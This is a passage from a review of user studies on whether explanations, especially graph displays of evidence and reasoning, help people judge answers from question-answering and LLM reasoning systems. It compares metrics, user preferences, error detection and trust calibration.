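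They classified the cases where explanations misled people. In 60–65% of them, the explanation was plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but its evidence gave only his birth name and religious order, without mentioning adoption. Another 30–35% involved misleading word overlap. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, citing a sentence about 30 teams playing in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people missed the right answer even though it was on the screen, as the mismatch between New York and Los Angeles would be.

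These explanations were short texts, so we can't tell from this experiment how a graph would affect readers. A graph might make it more obvious that nothing connects Saint Anthony to adoptive parents, or its arrows might make the connection look more secure than it is.

### Agreement scores and users' judgments

A system that scores better against gold evidence doesn't necessarily help users more. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, studied models that select an answer and supporting sentences for HotpotQA questions. They found two common faults. Some models used "silent facts", which affected the answer but were missing from the explanation, and some displayed "unused facts", which had nothing to do with the answer. In an existing model, 11.6% of answers came from outside the sentences it selected.

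Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Select and Forget, selects sentences and erases the rest before the model chooses an answer. The second keeps the original design but adds a training penalty when the answer and explanation don't match.

They then recruited 40 people, and each person judged the answers to 25 questions from one of the two new models, the original model or the gold data. The table compares the three models. Joint F1, which HotpotQA uses to rank systems, combines the scores for answers and evidence.

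| | Original model | Select and Forget | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Evidence F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Users' correct judgments, compared with original | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers that users accepted, compared with original | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |
| Users' overestimate of the model's accuracy | 2.9% | −6.4% | 0.9% |

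Joint F1 ranks the three models in the reverse order of how well people judged their answers. But with only three models, any unrelated score would have a one-in-six chance of doing this, and each condition had only about ten people. The study gives good reason not to assume that F1 measures usefulness, but only weak evidence that a higher F1 makes explanations less useful.

Schuff and colleagues proposed a score based on deletion instead:

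fact-removal score = share of answers that change when selected sentences are removed ÷ (1 + share that change when other sentences are removed)

With up to four sentences removed, the original model scored 0.66, Select and Forget scored 0.76, and the model with the training penalty scored 0.73. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the models with higher scores, but this ranking too covers only three models. The formula is also lenient, because a model would still score 0.5 if its answer changed no matter which sentences were removed.

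Users' judgments may have improved simply because the model with the training penalty showed them more of the evidence. It selected 93% of the gold sentences, compared with 85% for the original model, although it also included more irrelevant ones.

### What people prefer

People's opinions of explanations are a poor measure of how well they can use them. In González and colleagues' survey, at least 80% of workers found the responses helpful in every condition that included confidence or evidence, but the share of decisions they got right ranged from 68% to 78% across those conditions. Half of the workers who received only an answer also found it helpful.

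Much of the support for graphs is that people prefer them. Li and Du (2023), in *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 extract relations from a text, such as "Princess Anne, daughter of, Prince Jean", then highlighted them in the text as an explanation. A small group of volunteers compared explanations for ten questions without knowing which method had produced them. They "overwhelmingly" preferred the extracted graphs to highlights based on the model's attention. They also preferred explanations taken from the text to written reasoning, mainly because they would have had to verify the latter. The paper gives no vote counts.

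One of its examples asks for Princess Anne's paternal grandfather, who was Prince Robert. The three relations in the printed graph connect Anne to her father, Prince Jean, and Jean to his own grandfather and great-grandfather. The graph comes directly from the text, as the volunteers wanted, but it omits Prince Robert, so a reader would have to return to the text to find the answer.

The model in *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) answers questions about images. It receives a graph of the objects in an image and selects 15% of them as its explanation. Tilli and Vu compared these explanations with those from three other methods. Each of 16 people judged 18 pairs of explanations, three for each pairing of the four methods. The preference scores were 0.52 for Tilli and Vu's method, 0.35 for GNNExplainer, 0.09 for Integrated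 Gradients and 0.04 for random selection. Under the statistical model they used, these scores mean people would choose Tilli and Vu's method over GNNExplainer about 60% of the time.

People's preferences among the four explanation methods were more closely related to the question's wording than to the model's behavior. Preference had a correlation of 0.99 with how many of the question's words appeared in the explanation, but only −0.48 with the model's accuracy after the selected objects were removed. A strong negative correlation with accuracy would mean that people preferred the objects the model needed. Removing the objects chosen by Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy from about 95% to 33%, as large a drop as any method produced, yet people rarely preferred that method. Four methods are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but the pattern is what one would expect if people, who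 could not see what the model had used, judged whether an explanation looked relevant.

### Graphs compared with other displays

The best evidence that graphs help people find errors comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Into solutions to school mathematics problems, they planted nine kinds of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. Each of 125 participants checked ten solutions in one of four formats and had to identify the faulty step in any wrong solution. In the graph format, the nodes were quantities and the edges were the operations connecting them.

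| Format | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants were most accurate and fastest with the graph, and they also preferred it. However, all three interactive formats, including the graph, had a summary of the problem, color-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the solution. Compared with ordinary text, accuracy was 12 points higher with the graph and 7 points higher with interactive text, which had these features but no graph. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the 5-point difference between the graph and interactive text is about 6 points, so the graph itself may have added little.

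Nine in ten of the solutions in the pool were wrong, so the results are better evidence of how well people find errors than of how often they reject correct work. In normal use, errors would be rarer and people might look less carefully. The problems also contained all the information needed to check the solutions, whereas a reader of the two-city graph may have to look up a population.

Graphs did less well with long reasoning. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) designed displays for the text that reasoning models write before answering, which can run to thousands of words. They showed four experts a graph with arrows, a timeline and nested boxes. One expert valued the arrows, but the others preferred the timeline and boxes. Felder and colleagues dropped the graph because crossing lines made dense reasoning harder to follow and the reasoning rarely branched. In their main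 study, 18 people summarized the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort using the timeline or boxes than reading the raw text. People who understand a strategy may still miss a mistake in it, and Felder and colleagues don't claim that the text accurately reflects the model's underlying process.

Other systems combine a graph with other aids, which makes the graph's contribution hard to isolate. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which displays reasoning as arcs and linked nodes and also detects possible errors automatically. In interviews, 16 participants reported that it helped them locate faulty steps and their causes better than plain text did, but much of that benefit may have come from the automatic detection.

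*Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025) let users delete faulty steps from a graph and add their own premises. This raised the accuracy of the final answers by up to 24 percentage points over systems without such interaction. Some of the gain may come from the users' own knowledge. A user who replaced the Los Angeles figure with New York's population would improve the graph, but might have made the same correction if the reasoning had been written as a paragraph.

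### Graph size and missing premises

Zhou and colleagues' solutions had four to seven steps, and ReasonGraphQA's graphs average 4.2 nodes and 5.3 edges. Half of EntailmentBank's trees have 3 to 17 steps, so results from small graphs may not apply to the larger trees.

One response is to show less at a time. *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering* cites psychological research showing that people prefer minimal explanations focused on one aspect of a question. Dalvi and colleagues' interactive version explains one level of the tree and lets the user ask for more. But a user who stops early can miss an error. For the Los Angeles graph, the top level of an entailment tree would state that the capital of China has 21.886 million inhabitants, that the largest city in the United States has 3.9 million, and that Beijing is therefore larger. That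 step is valid, and the switch from New York to Los Angeles appears only on the level below.

Leaving out obvious premises also makes a graph shorter, and readers can often supply them, but this can hide a gap in the argument. EntailmentWriter's tree about mosquitoes and carbon dioxide lacked the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. Most adults know this, so they might approve the tree without noticing that they had supplied the missing fact themselves. A child, or an adult reading about an unfamiliar subject, would be more likely to get stuck.

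### Misplaced trust

An explanation that increases trust is useful only if it makes people more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones. Pather reports a substantial increase in users' trust, but that alone doesn't show that they trusted the right answers. González and colleagues cite earlier research on judging the sentiment of texts and answering law school admission questions, where explanations worked no better than confidence scores and made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

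They suggest that their own results were better because evidence for a factual question gives the reader new information to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation in sentiment classification highlights words the reader can already see. Zhou and colleagues' results also support the view that people can check reasoning well when they have the relevant information in front of them. Neither result shows that a reader can detect a false fact that fits the argument, such as the wrong population for the right city.

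None of these experiments directly tested whether people could predict a system's next answer. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped with such predictions, but their observers were language models. A person who sees the Los Angeles error might expect the system to confuse cities again. But if the system actually compared the two countries' populations, a better prediction would be that it will go wrong whenever the more populous country has the smaller city.
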